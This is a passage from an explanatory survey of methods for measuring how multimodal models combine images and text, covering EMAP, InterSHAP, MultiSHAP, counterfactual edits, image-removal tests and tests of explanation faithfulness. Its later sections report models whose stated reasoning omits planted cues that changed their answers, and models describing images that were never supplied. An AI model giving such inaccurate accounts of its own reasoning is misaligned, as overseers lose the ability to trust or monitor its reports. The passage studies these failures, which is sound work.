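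The problem is worse for models that judge whether an image and a caption match. If a model correctly says that a picture of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat, it will usually say the same when the picture is replaced with a random one. Its accuracy on such pairs hardly changes, so the image seems irrelevant even though the judgement requires it.

Hu, Li and Zhou (2022) add in *SHAPE* that swapping modalities at random breaks the link between them and effectively creates a new dataset. A replacement can also come from an example whose correct answer is the same or different. These two cases push the score in opposite directions and can cancel out, which isn't visible in the overall score.

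Accuracy is still the right measure for some purposes. If the hospital wants to know whether it could save money by not sending X-rays to the vendor, it needs to measure the drop in correct diagnoses. But a drop doesn't show that the model combines its inputs, because Model B would also lose accuracy without its images.

### Taking the interactions out

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduce EMAP, which removes cross-modal interactions from a trained model's outputs. It replaces those outputs with the closest set that a purely additive model could have produced. If accuracy stays the same, the model's accuracy on these examples didn't depend on cross-modal interactions.

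The first step is to pair every text in the test set with every image and record the model's logits. With two patients, the table might look like this, where a positive number means "pneumonia":

| | Hazy X-ray | Clear X-ray | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note with fever | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Note without fever | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Mean | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

The first patient has the fever and the hazy X-ray, and the second has neither. The other two cells are mismatched pairs. EMAP replaces each output with its row mean plus its column mean, minus the mean of the whole table:

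additive output = text mean + image mean − grand mean

For the first patient, this gives 1 + 1 − (−0.5) = 2.5, and for the second, −2 − 2 − (−0.5) = −3.5. The subtraction is necessary because each of the two means already includes the model's general tendency to answer "pneumonia", which would otherwise count twice. (One formula in the paper has a plus sign before the grand mean, but the algorithm and the proof subtract it.)

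EMAP removes 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 from the first patient's score, which is the average interaction from the three-way split over all four choices of reference X-ray and note. With the second patient's X-ray and note as references, the interaction is 4 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 6. In the other three choices, at least one reference is the first patient's own X-ray or note, so the interaction is 0. The average of 6, 0, 0 and 0 is 1.5. In larger datasets, EMAP likewise removes the interaction averaged over every choice of references from the dataset.

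Both patients keep their diagnoses, although the model's output depends on the combination of fever and haze. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when a model combines its inputs, and unchanged accuracy shows only that an additive model would have done as well. Hessel and Lee count 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one image feature and one text feature, and an additive model can get every answer right for 14 of them.

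The two exceptions depend on whether the features agree. Suppose a model checks whether a note belongs to an X-ray, and outputs 2 for matching pairs and −2 for mismatched ones. Every row and column mean is 0, so EMAP outputs 0 for every pair, which is no better than guessing. With more features, additive models fail much more often. Hessel and Lee sampled over 5 million random logical functions of three image features and three text features, and an additive model couldn't fit any of them perfectly.

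They first ran EMAP on tasks that should require combination. In a synthetic task, each example had two random vectors, and the correct answer depended on whether their dot product was positive, which no one can tell from either vector alone. They also used GQA and VQA2, a version of VQA. The makers of both balanced the questions so that models couldn't do well from one modality. A neural network learned the synthetic task, and LXMERT answered the questions:

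| Task | Accuracy | Without interactions | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 99.0% | 53.8% | 50% (guessing) |
| VQA2 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% (most common answer) |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% (most common answer) |

Without interactions between image and text, LXMERT did about as well as text-only models, which reach 44.3% on VQA2 and 41.1% on GQA.

By contrast, removing the interactions from the best model made almost no difference on six of seven tasks that nobody had balanced, such as judging the sentiment of tweets with pictures or the intention behind Instagram posts. The exception was a task about how a tweet's text and image relate, where the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 53.4 to 51.0.

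On one of the sentiment tasks, a model that could combine text and images reached 80.9% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for a linear model that could only add their contributions. The first model still reached 80.7% when its interactions between text and images were removed, so nearly all of its advantage came from something else, perhaps a better use of each modality separately. Comparing only the two models' accuracies would have wrongly suggested that the advantage came from combining text and images.

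Hessel and Lee stress that these findings concern particular models on particular datasets. A model may only add up the separate contributions of each modality because the task requires nothing more, or because it had too few examples to learn how the inputs interact. The findings are also limited to models from 2020 or earlier.

EMAP requires many queries because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. For large datasets, Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of 500 examples, each of which takes 250,000 queries. At one cent per query, each sample would cost $2,500. Almost all of these queries combine inputs from different examples, and if contradictions between those inputs change the model's output, EMAP's averages include those changes.

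### The interaction as a percentage

In *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure that doesn't depend on whether the model's predictions are correct. They also criticise EMAP for handling only two modalities and for applying only to whole datasets. This criticism is a little harsh, since Hessel and Lee write that EMAP extends easily to more modalities and use it, with caveats, on single examples.

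Their own measure, InterSHAP, builds on the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to pairs. For an image and a text, it comes down to the three-way split:

InterSHAP = |interaction| / (|image effect| + |text effect| + |interaction|)

Model A gets 1.5/3.5 = 43%, and model B gets 0%, so InterSHAP separates the two models that had identical Shapley shares.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data built with XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The function itself scored 0.0% when one modality contained all the information and 99.7% when the information was spread over both. Neural networks trained on the same data scored 0.2% and 98.0%.

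A trained network scored 38.6% on data that held the same information in both modalities. The formula drops the sign of the interaction, so this score may reflect duplicated evidence rather than the network combining different evidence from the two modalities. For example, a model for which either input is enough has effects of 1 and 1 for the inputs and −1 for their interaction, and it scores 33%.

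On random data with nothing to learn, the network's InterSHAP score was 57.8%. Wenderoth and colleagues present this as evidence that InterSHAP works whether or not the model performs well. It at least shows that a high score doesn't mean the model is good. The EMAP difference on the same data was only 0.6 points, because EMAP measures how interactions affect accuracy, and here they couldn't improve it.

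The version for whole datasets has another weakness because it averages the signed interactions over all examples before taking the absolute value. If the note strengthens the evidence in the X-ray for half of the patients and duplicates it for the other half, the average could be zero. Wenderoth and colleagues want opposite effects to cancel to keep the score from being inflated, but the hospital would conclude that its model never combines the note and the X-ray. Their local version computes a percentage for each example before averaging. On random data, the average was 40.0%.

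Scores for more than two modalities are not directly comparable with those for two. On the data that required every modality, the trained networks' score fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. Part of this drop may come from the formula, which counts only pairs. A model that responds only when all its inputs are present scores 75% with three inputs and 67% with four, even though only their combination matters.

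Researchers who develop training methods have since used InterSHAP to check whether their models combine modalities more. *InfMasking* (2026) reports that the InterSHAP score rose from 0.25% to 8.91% on one set of memes and from 3.81% to 6.73% on another. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports smaller increases, from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on medical data from MIMIC.

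Such low percentages fit what Hessel and Lee found on unbalanced tasks, but the percentages may partly reflect interactions that cancelled out across examples. InterSHAP also uses class probabilities, while EMAP uses logits, so a model could be perfectly additive by one measure but not the other.

### Which words go with which regions

If the hospital learns that 43% of a diagnosis came from the interaction between the X-ray and the note, a doctor would want to know which finding on the X-ray the model connected with which phrase in the note.

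DIME, by Lyu and colleagues, splits the model's logit for an answer into an additive part and an interaction part, using the same kind of re-pairing as EMAP. It then runs LIME on each part to produce separate heat maps. In the hospital's model, the letters in the corner might appear on the additive map because they raise the score whichever note they are paired with. The hazy patch might appear on the interaction map because it affects the score only when the note reports a fever.

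This method takes many queries because the analyst has to pair each altered X-ray with a sample of notes to find its additive part. With 1,000 altered copies and 50 notes, she needs 50,000 queries for the X-ray alone. The interaction maps also don't link particular regions to particular phrases, so if two regions and two phrases appear on them, she can't tell which belong together.

MultiSHAP, by Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, gives a number to every pair of an image patch *i* and a word *j*. For a set *R* of other parts that are intact, the pair's joint effect is

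Δᵢⱼ(*R*) = *S*(*R* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *S*(*R* ∪ {*i*}) − *S*(*R* ∪ {*j*}) + *S*(*R*)

This is the interaction from the three-way split, with a patch and a word in place of the whole image and text. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted sum over all such sets. If the input has *M* parts in total and *R* has *r* of them, then

Φᵢⱼ = Σ_R (*r*! (*M* − *r* − 2)! / (2(*M* − 1)!)) × Δᵢⱼ(*R*)

A positive value, which Wang and Wang call synergy, means that the patch and the word contribute more together than separately. They call a negative value suppression, and it can mean either that the two conflict or that they contain the same evidence.

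The sum has too many terms to compute in full, so Wang and Wang draw *K* random sets and average Δᵢⱼ over them. This average omits the formula's factor of ½, which doubles the results but doesn't affect comparisons between pairs. A bigger issue is that the formula gives every *size* of set the same total weight, while drawing sets uniformly gives every *set* the same weight and produces a different measure, the Banzhaf interaction. They write that they also balance the sizes of the sets they draw, which would reduce the difference, but the algorithm in their paper draws uniformly.

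In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary heat maps don't show how images and texts interact because the maps score each part alone. Their method, developed for models such as CLIP, uses a weighted version of the Banzhaf measure.

Wang and Wang say that the number of queries grows with *K* × *m* × *n*, where *K* is the number of random sets, *m* the number of patches and *n* the number of words. With 128 random sets, 49 patches and ten words, the product is 62,720. At one cent per query, one explanation would cost about $630, compared with $42 for a full greedy search over 64 regions. The exact number of queries depends on the program. The printed algorithm scores a patch-word pair only when a random set contains neither part, which happens about a quarter of the time. It needs about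 47,000 queries as written, or about 20,000 if it reuses earlier scores.

MultiSHAP took 70 seconds per example on a laptop when using 128 sets. Wang and Wang write that it also works on closed models, but their reported experiments use ViLT, GestaltMML and CLIP, which are all open and small by current standards. For questions, the method also needs the score of a chosen answer, which many commercial interfaces don't return.

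In one of Wang and Wang's examples, a model was asked what colour the top of a bottle in a fridge was and answered "orange" instead of "white". The map showed strong positive interactions between the question and colourful objects lower in the fridge, which are a plausible source of the error. The same model correctly answered "no" when asked whether both dogs in another photograph were white, and most of the interaction was negative. Wang and Wang interpret this as the model filtering out misleading evidence from the white dog, but the negative value isn't enough to confirm that, because redundant evidence would also produce one.

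The score is also ambiguous when the model answers wrongly, because Wang and Wang describe it as the logit of the predicted answer but define it with the correct one. For the bottle, a positive interaction could mean that the objects raised the logit of "orange" or that of "white", and these would call for opposite explanations.

The MultiSHAP paper also reports the share of the total interaction that is positive. It averaged 0.515 for photographs from VQA2, 0.517 for faces of patients with rare diseases, and 0.558 and 0.537 for two sets of captions. These figures are hard to interpret because random errors around zero would give about 0.5 even if the model had no interactions. Each pair's value is estimated from about 32 measurements if the program draws its sets uniformly, so the errors may be large. Running MultiSHAP on a model that only adds separate contributions from the image and the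 text, with its logits as the score, would show how much of the result is noise.

Wang and Wang found a higher average share for diseases with more distinctive faces: 0.613 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which has very recognisable features, 0.591 for Noonan syndrome and 0.543 for Angelman syndrome. One would expect this order if the model combined the question with facial features, but three diseases are too few to establish a trend.

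MultiSHAP also scores only pairs. If the model's output depends on the hazy patch, the fever and the patient's age together, the method spreads that effect over several pairs. Scoring every group of three would take many more queries.

Some researchers claim that a trained network's output for a given input is close to the sum of a small number of interactions among the input's parts, and that the other interactions are nearly zero. If so, an analyst could search for the few large ones instead of scoring every combination. Critics dispute the claim, and one reason for caution is that the number of large interactions depends on the reference and the score function. A model with no large interactions when scored in log-odds can have many when scored in probabilities.

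## Editing inputs to test a decision

Suppose an attribution method assigns the X-ray 70% of the credit for "pneumonia" and the note 30%. The doctor still doesn't know what would have changed the diagnosis. Without the hazy patch on the X-ray, the model might have answered "no acute finding", or it might still have answered "pneumonia" because of the letters in the corner of the image.

A counterfactual explanation fills this gap with an edited input, close to the original, on which the model gives a different answer. For example, the hospital might find that the model answers "no acute finding" when the letters are removed and nothing else changes. Anyone with query access can check this by running the model on the edited X-ray.

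One decision usually has many counterfactuals. Removing the letters might change the answer, and so might changing "fever" to "no fever" in the note. The edit a search returns depends on how it measures closeness to the original. The smallest edit is often useless, because noise too faint for people to see can change an image model's answer. A useful search therefore has to favour realistic edits.

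### How CMA finds its edits

Hasić and colleagues' Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA) searches for edits to the image and the text together. It works on models that choose from a fixed set of answers, and it tracks the log-odds of the original answer against all the others.

To edit the text, CMA divides it into lines or sentences. A generative model trained on similar texts proposes replacements for a line. CMA discards the implausible ones and favours those that make the original answer less likely.

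To edit the image, CMA adds noise to it and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, which produces a slightly different but realistic picture. It can limit the change to a small window. CMA develops several candidates at once. As the diffusion model removes the noise, CMA periodically queries the classifier, copies the candidates that most lower the probability of the original answer, and drops weaker ones.

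CMA accepts a candidate only if the classifier gives a new answer and keeps giving it after several more rounds of adding and removing noise. This helps exclude edits that change the answer only because of a fragile pattern of pixels. CMA then keeps a few accepted candidates that are close to the original. If none passes, it uses the candidate with the lowest score and flags the search as unsuccessful.

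The accepted edits then serve as references for the split into image, text and interaction. Suppose CMA removed the letters from the X-ray and the cough from the note, and the log-odds of "pneumonia" were:

| | Original note | Edited note |
|---|---|---|
| Original X-ray | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Edited X-ray | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The image effect is 2.5 − (−1.5) = 4.0, the text effect is −1.0 − (−1.5) = 0.5, and the interaction is zero, so the image accounts for 89% of the total. The edit to the note was unnecessary, because the table shows that removing the letters and keeping the original note lowers the probability of "pneumonia" to 27%.

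These shares hold only for this pair of edits. If the search had rewritten more of the note and left the X-ray almost unchanged, the text would have received a larger share.

### Planted shortcuts

An X-ray should often determine the diagnosis, so a high image share isn't suspicious in itself. CMA therefore compares the three effects with those for a reference group of inputs and flags decisions that look unusual. It measures how unusual a decision is by its distance to the 25th most similar input in the group.

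Hasić and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained to use shortcuts. They trained one model to tell normal from abnormal using 2,182 studies from OpenI, a collection of chest X-rays with reports. In 6% of the studies, a hospital's letters on the X-ray indicated "abnormal". In Synthetic MNIST, which pairs handwritten digits with short text records, the shortcut was a 3×3-pixel marker in the corner of the image or a telltale line in the text. They kept only the test cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut despite contrary evidence.

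The detection score was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut decision looks more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 is guessing). The localization score was the area shared by the highlighted region and the real shortcut, divided by their combined area.

| Method | Detection, MNIST | Detection, OpenI | Image overlap, MNIST | Image overlap, OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
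| CMA | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | – | – |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

InterSHAP detected the shortcuts about as well, so detection doesn't require realistic edits. The edits are useful because they show what to look at. In one OpenI case, removing the letters changed the prediction from "abnormal" to "normal", while editing only the report didn't change it. EAGLE's overlap is probably low partly because its regions are coarse, and a tiny marker fills only a fraction of one.

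The perfect detection score on OpenI is based on at most ten X-rays with the shortcut and ten without. CMA also detected text shortcuts less reliably than image shortcuts. When it flagged decisions in the most unusual 10%, it caught every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

A bigger problem is that CMA may miss common shortcuts because they look typical. Only four of the 100 OpenI inputs in the reference group had the planted letters. If 30 had them, another X-ray with the letters would probably have at least 25 close neighbours, and CMA wouldn't flag it. A hospital that takes a third of its X-rays with portable machines could therefore miss the shortcut it is worried about, unless someone also looked at the edits for unflagged decisions.

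### CMA through a commercial interface

Hasić and colleagues tested Qwen3.8 Omni Flash on 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had an image, a description and five possible answers, and the commercial interface returned probabilities for the first token of the answer. The average text share rose from 29.8% for the shortest descriptions to 52.7% for the longest, while the image share fell from 41.8% to 16.1%.

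They say that CMA "correctly" measured this shift. That is plausible, but nobody knows the right shares for these cases, so the result mainly shows that CMA can run without the weights, though not if the interface returns only text.

CMA also needs generative models that suit the data, and an edit can be realistic without making medical sense. A search takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, which is acceptable for reviewing past decisions but slow for an emergency department.

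### Leaving out the image

An analyst who can't run such a search can choose the edit herself. The simplest edit is to leave out the image and ask the same question.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two medical journals' multiple-choice questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, but it fell further on 743 questions from *NEJM*. They also selected 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image, on which guessing would give 20% accuracy.

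| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | Image required, with image | Image required, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o often refused to answer without an image, and the test counted a refusal as an error, so its 3.4% doesn't mean that it relied on images more than the other models did.

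The other models probably got some of their clues from the answer options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%. The model may have used the wrong options to work out the right one, or recognised the whole question from its training data. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, controls for such clues in another way, by removing the question but keeping the image and the options.

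*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The calculation doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so this result is less dramatic than it sounds. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that gets 70% of such questions right with the images could keep 71% of its accuracy without them by tossing a coin.

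The prompt also affects the result. GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess. An analyst who removes the image should therefore leave the prompt unchanged, so that she tests only one edit.

Asadi and colleagues asked models 200 questions about images that nobody had supplied. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Failing to mention a missing image can be dangerous. If an X-ray failed to upload, the hospital might receive a diagnosis instead of an error message.

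### What a correct answer without the image shows

If a model answers a question correctly without the image, it either made a lucky guess or could answer from the text, the options and what it learned in training. This doesn't show that the model ignores the image when it has one, since either the image or the other information may be enough. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats comparing answers with and without the image as only a proxy for whether the model used it.

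Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the average radiologist and all the leading multimodal models they compared it with. This shows that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered from their text alone, but it gives no evidence about how the multimodal models use X-rays.

Luck matters more when researchers combine the results of several models. For 2,190 of the 4,751 questions (46%) in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly without the image. Some of these answers were probably lucky. If five models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time. Luck had a smaller effect here than that figure suggests, because 1,935 of the questions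 were open-ended.

Asadi and colleagues use the same kind of count to clean up benchmarks, removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This left 240 of 1,042 questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on those 240, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The remaining questions probably include many whose text suggests a wrong answer, so the low score doesn't show that GPT-5.1 can't use images. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating these scores as absolute.

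Some benchmarks are much harder to answer without the image than others. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered only 1% to 9% of the questions correctly without it.

### Swapped and contradictory inputs

Swapping the image for one that supports a different answer is more informative. If the text stays the same and the model reliably switches to the new answer, the image must have caused the switch.

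Gu and colleagues replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions with new ones that matched one of the wrong options, and counted that option as correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, and o3's from 76.7% to 52.5%. They conclude that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers instead of interpreting the images.

I think the numbers are more favourable to the models than that. GPT-5 was wrong on only 16.7% of the original questions, so on at least 35% of them it must have switched from the original answer to the new one, which shows that the image influenced those decisions. The accuracy figures don't show whether the other answers stayed the same or changed to a third option. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. With 40 questions, the standard error is about 8 percentage points.

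An analyst can also make the inputs contradict each other, for example by pairing the hazy X-ray with a note that says "chest X-ray clear". *CLASH* (2025) sorts the responses to such pairs into those that follow the image, follow the text, point out the conflict or do none of these. A doctor would usually want the model to point out the conflict, and a count of right and wrong answers would not show whether it did.

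*SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) tests models on photographs with misleading text inserted into the scene. When asked which country a photograph showed, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the text in 37.7% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 56.8%. When asked whether the text fitted the scene, Gemini detected only 35.2% of the conflicts and GPT-4o-mini only 13.9%. Gemini's rate of following the text depended on the photographs used, ranging from 24.3% to 62.5% across sets.

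The outcome also depends on how easy the image is to read. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models stopped correcting a wrong count in the prompt as the number of objects in the image rose. A contradiction test therefore shows only which input prevailed in that conflict. For example, a model might follow a note that contradicts a faint haze in the image, but not one that contradicts an obvious fracture.

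### Hiding one concept in many images

*Hide and Seek* tests whether a concept matters in general by masking it in many images. It takes the 50 images that best match a word such as "tie", hides the patches of each image that best match the word, usually about 7% of the picture, and records how much the score falls in the model being explained. The concept's overall score is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls.

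The researchers compared these scores with the effects of hiding concepts whose locations they knew or had found with a separate detector. Across three classifiers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.42 to 0.62 for photographs of faces and 0.26 to 0.34 for everyday scenes. No competing method exceeded 0.32 on the faces or 0.21 on the scenes, although one of them, TCAV, uses the model's internals.

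The comparison favours *Hide and Seek* because the reference scores also come from masking. The researchers therefore added a coloured block as a shortcut to between 0% and 100% of the training images, and trained a classifier at each percentage. As the classifiers came to depend on the block, the average score for real concepts fell, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.85 on the two datasets. This is good evidence that the scores reflect how much a model uses real concepts overall, but not that they rank the concepts correctly.

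Dividing by the standard deviation can also hide a rare but serious shortcut. Suppose covering the letters lowers the probability of "pneumonia" by 0.60 in ten of 50 X-rays and has no effect on the rest. The average drop is 0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the score is 0.5. A trivial feature that lowers the probability by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, scores 2. The hospital should also check the drop for each X-ray.

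The researchers also applied the method to ten captioning models and 79 kinds of object, measuring how hiding an object changed the probabilities of male and female words. Ties were among the 20 most male-associated objects for nine models, and cakes were among the 20 most female-associated for seven. The three exceptions for cakes were LLaVA, BakLLaVA and GPT-4o, which are the closest to today's conversational models. Some objects were in a top 20 for only six models, which is weak evidence, since random rankings would probably produce one or two such objects out of 79. Hiding a tie may also hide part of the person wearing it, so the tie alone may not explain the effect.

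Repeated evidence can make the results of this method misleading too. PRUE, a model that outlines crop fields, receives one satellite image from planting season and one from harvest. Hiding areas of mixed cultivation in either image alone had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large one. The researchers conclude that PRUE has learned that these areas change with the seasons. A simpler explanation is that PRUE could get the information it needed from either image.

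*Hide and Seek* can't test concepts without a location, such as lighting, because there is nothing to mask.

### Searching for descriptions that trigger a class

UNBOX, by Carnemolla and colleagues, can find cues that nobody thought to test. It explains image classifiers, not models that also take text. It scores pictures generated from whole descriptions. It also generates a picture from each important word in the best descriptions and keeps the five words whose pictures score highest.

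Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes and two classifiers, and measured how similar the five words were to the class name. UNBOX scored 0.64 on ResNet-50 and 0.49 on ViT-B/16, a transformer. CLIP-Dissect, which uses the model's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 and 0.27. Random words scored 0.03.

A high similarity score isn't always a good sign, as Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge. For ResNet-50's "snorkel" class, UNBOX found that water, waves and sea animals often triggered the classifier. These words describe a shortcut that an auditor would want to know about, but they score lower than "snorkel" would.

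A more direct test of the shortcuts used Waterbirds. UNBOX produced "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds, and these words were used to find training photographs with the unusual background. A classifier retrained with this information got 88.6% right in its worst group of photographs, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. The words therefore identified the real problem, although fixing it required the training data, which UNBOX itself doesn't need.

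The search takes about 15 seconds per step on two high-end graphics processors and can run for 1,000 steps, or just over four hours for one class. It works poorly when a classifier relies on textures that are hard to put into words. In the "howler monkey" class, for example, dense foliage and subtle textures provided too little information to guide the search.

To find out whether a classifier used the waves in a particular photograph of a snorkel, an analyst would have to edit the waves out and query the classifier again. A generated picture of waves that the classifier labels "snorkel" shows only that waves can be enough for that answer.

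## Asking the model to explain itself

Users can also ask a model that answers in text for its reasons. Suppose the hospital's model outputs, "I saw a hazy patch low in the right lung, which together with the fever and cough indicates pneumonia."

The model generates this explanation from the X-ray, the note, its earlier answer and the request to explain it, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached that answer. Radiology reports often mention haze alongside pneumonia, so a model trained on them could cite haze even if it had relied on the letters in the corner.

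Many models also print reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more closely connected to the answer because the model receives it as input when it writes the answer. But the X-ray is still part of the input, and the letters can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning may also come too late to affect the answer. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) found that the 18 vision-language models they studied tended to commit to an answer early and then reinforce it instead of revising it.

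### Planting a cue

An analyst can test a model's explanation by adding a cue whose effect she can measure. She asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model reliably switches to the hinted answer, the hint caused the change, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint has left out a cause.

Turpin and colleagues ran this test on text models in 2023. For example, they suggested an answer in the prompt or gave worked examples in which the answer was always A. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the suggestions shifted the answers significantly, but the printed reasoning did not mention them.

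Models trained to reason before answering have been better at reporting what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When a cue changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that a model may not recognise the cue, in which case we shouldn't expect the model to mention it. That might excuse the omission, but the explanation would still leave out a cause of the answer.

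Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, planted cues in images as well as text. In one task, the model had to name the colour of a polygon. Marks in the image or a written hint endorsed a wrong colour, but the polygon itself stayed the same. They compared 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly without cues:

| | Marks only | Marks and written hint |
|---|---|---|
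| Chose the endorsed wrong answer | 44 (88%) | 49 (98%) |
| Chose it and mentioned no cue | 40 (80%) | 6 (12%) |

The model made more errors than before, but someone who counted only the unacknowledged ones would think it had improved. An explanation that mentions one cue can also hide another. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers in the second column, 35 mentioned only the written hint and eight mentioned the marks.

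Mentioning a cue doesn't show whether the model followed it. With both cues present, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned at least one in all 48 of its scenes but followed them in 24. Asking models to disclose more didn't reliably help. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues, unacknowledged errors fell from six to zero in 40 scenes, but the model still chose the wrong answer in 39. All four models in the study were small. One of them, Gemma3, mentioned cues less often after the researchers added the written hint.

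Larger models also omit cues. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six models on questions about chest X-rays, altering the text and images. Proprietary models scored 25.0% and open ones 1.4% on causal attribution, which concerns whether the reasoning acknowledges what influenced it. Changes to the text shifted the explanations more than changes to the image did. Rahimiakbar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models mentioned subtle cues in images less often than explicit ones in text. An explanation is therefore likely to omit a cue such as small letters in the corner of an X-ray.

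### Removing the evidence that the explanation cites

The analyst can also test the reasons the model does give. If it cites the hazy patch, she can replace the patch with clear lung and ask again.

Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *EDCT-Bench*. They ask a model for an answer and an explanation, and a language model lists the visual features that the explanation cites. An image editor changes one of these features, and a program checks that the change is mostly confined to the right region. They then repeat the question, and a language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited image.

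The answer doesn't always have to change. A car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen, but the new explanation must stop citing the headlights. In one failure, the editor replaced the strings of a racket with a solid surface, but the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of six models on 300 image-question pairs, with both the answer and the explanation consistent in 60% of tests. The lowest score was 44%. For every model, the answer passed more often than the explanation after the first edit, so the models sometimes updated the answer but kept citing evidence that was gone. The scores depend somewhat on the judge, and Gemini's fell to 54% when GPT-5.2 was the judge.

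A model may fail because it misread the edited image, even if its explanation is accurate. It can also pass with an incomplete explanation, since the method edits only what the explanation cites. If the hospital's model needs both the hazy patch and the letters, removing the patch changes the answer, so the model passes even if its explanation leaves out the letters.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) avoids this restriction by removing an object first and then checking whether the explanations mention it. The researchers measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers move:

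shift = ½ Σ |*p*(answer | original image) − *p*(answer | edited image)|

If the probability of "pneumonia" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 and that of the only other answer rises from 0.05 to 0.40, the shift is 0.35. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many images, between the size of the shift and whether an explanation mentions the object. A model whose explanations mention the objects that most affect its answers should score high.

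The correlations were weak for all eight open models. They averaged 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other for explanations written after the answer, but only 0.20 and 0.13 for reasoning written before it, which is surprising because that reasoning can influence the answer.

Noise may account for part of the difference. As a control, the researchers told the editor to reproduce 500 images without removing anything, and tested Qwen3.5-9B on them. The average shift was 0.035 when the model answered first and 0.079 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.096 and 0.138 when an object was removed. With reasoning first, the shift in the control was therefore more than half the shift from removing an object. Shifts unrelated to the object weaken the correlation even if the reasoning mentions the right objects.

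The researchers also report a simpler score, which counts a failure only when the top answer changes and neither explanation mentions the object. The averages were between 0.90 and 0.95, mostly because few answers changed. If removing objects changes 6% of the answers, a model that never mentions the removed objects still scores 0.94.

### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP compares the inputs that drive the model's answer with those that drive its explanation. It computes the Shapley values described earlier for each.

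The first step is the same as for the text shares of generative models. For an answer of *K* tokens, each part *j* of the input gets the contribution

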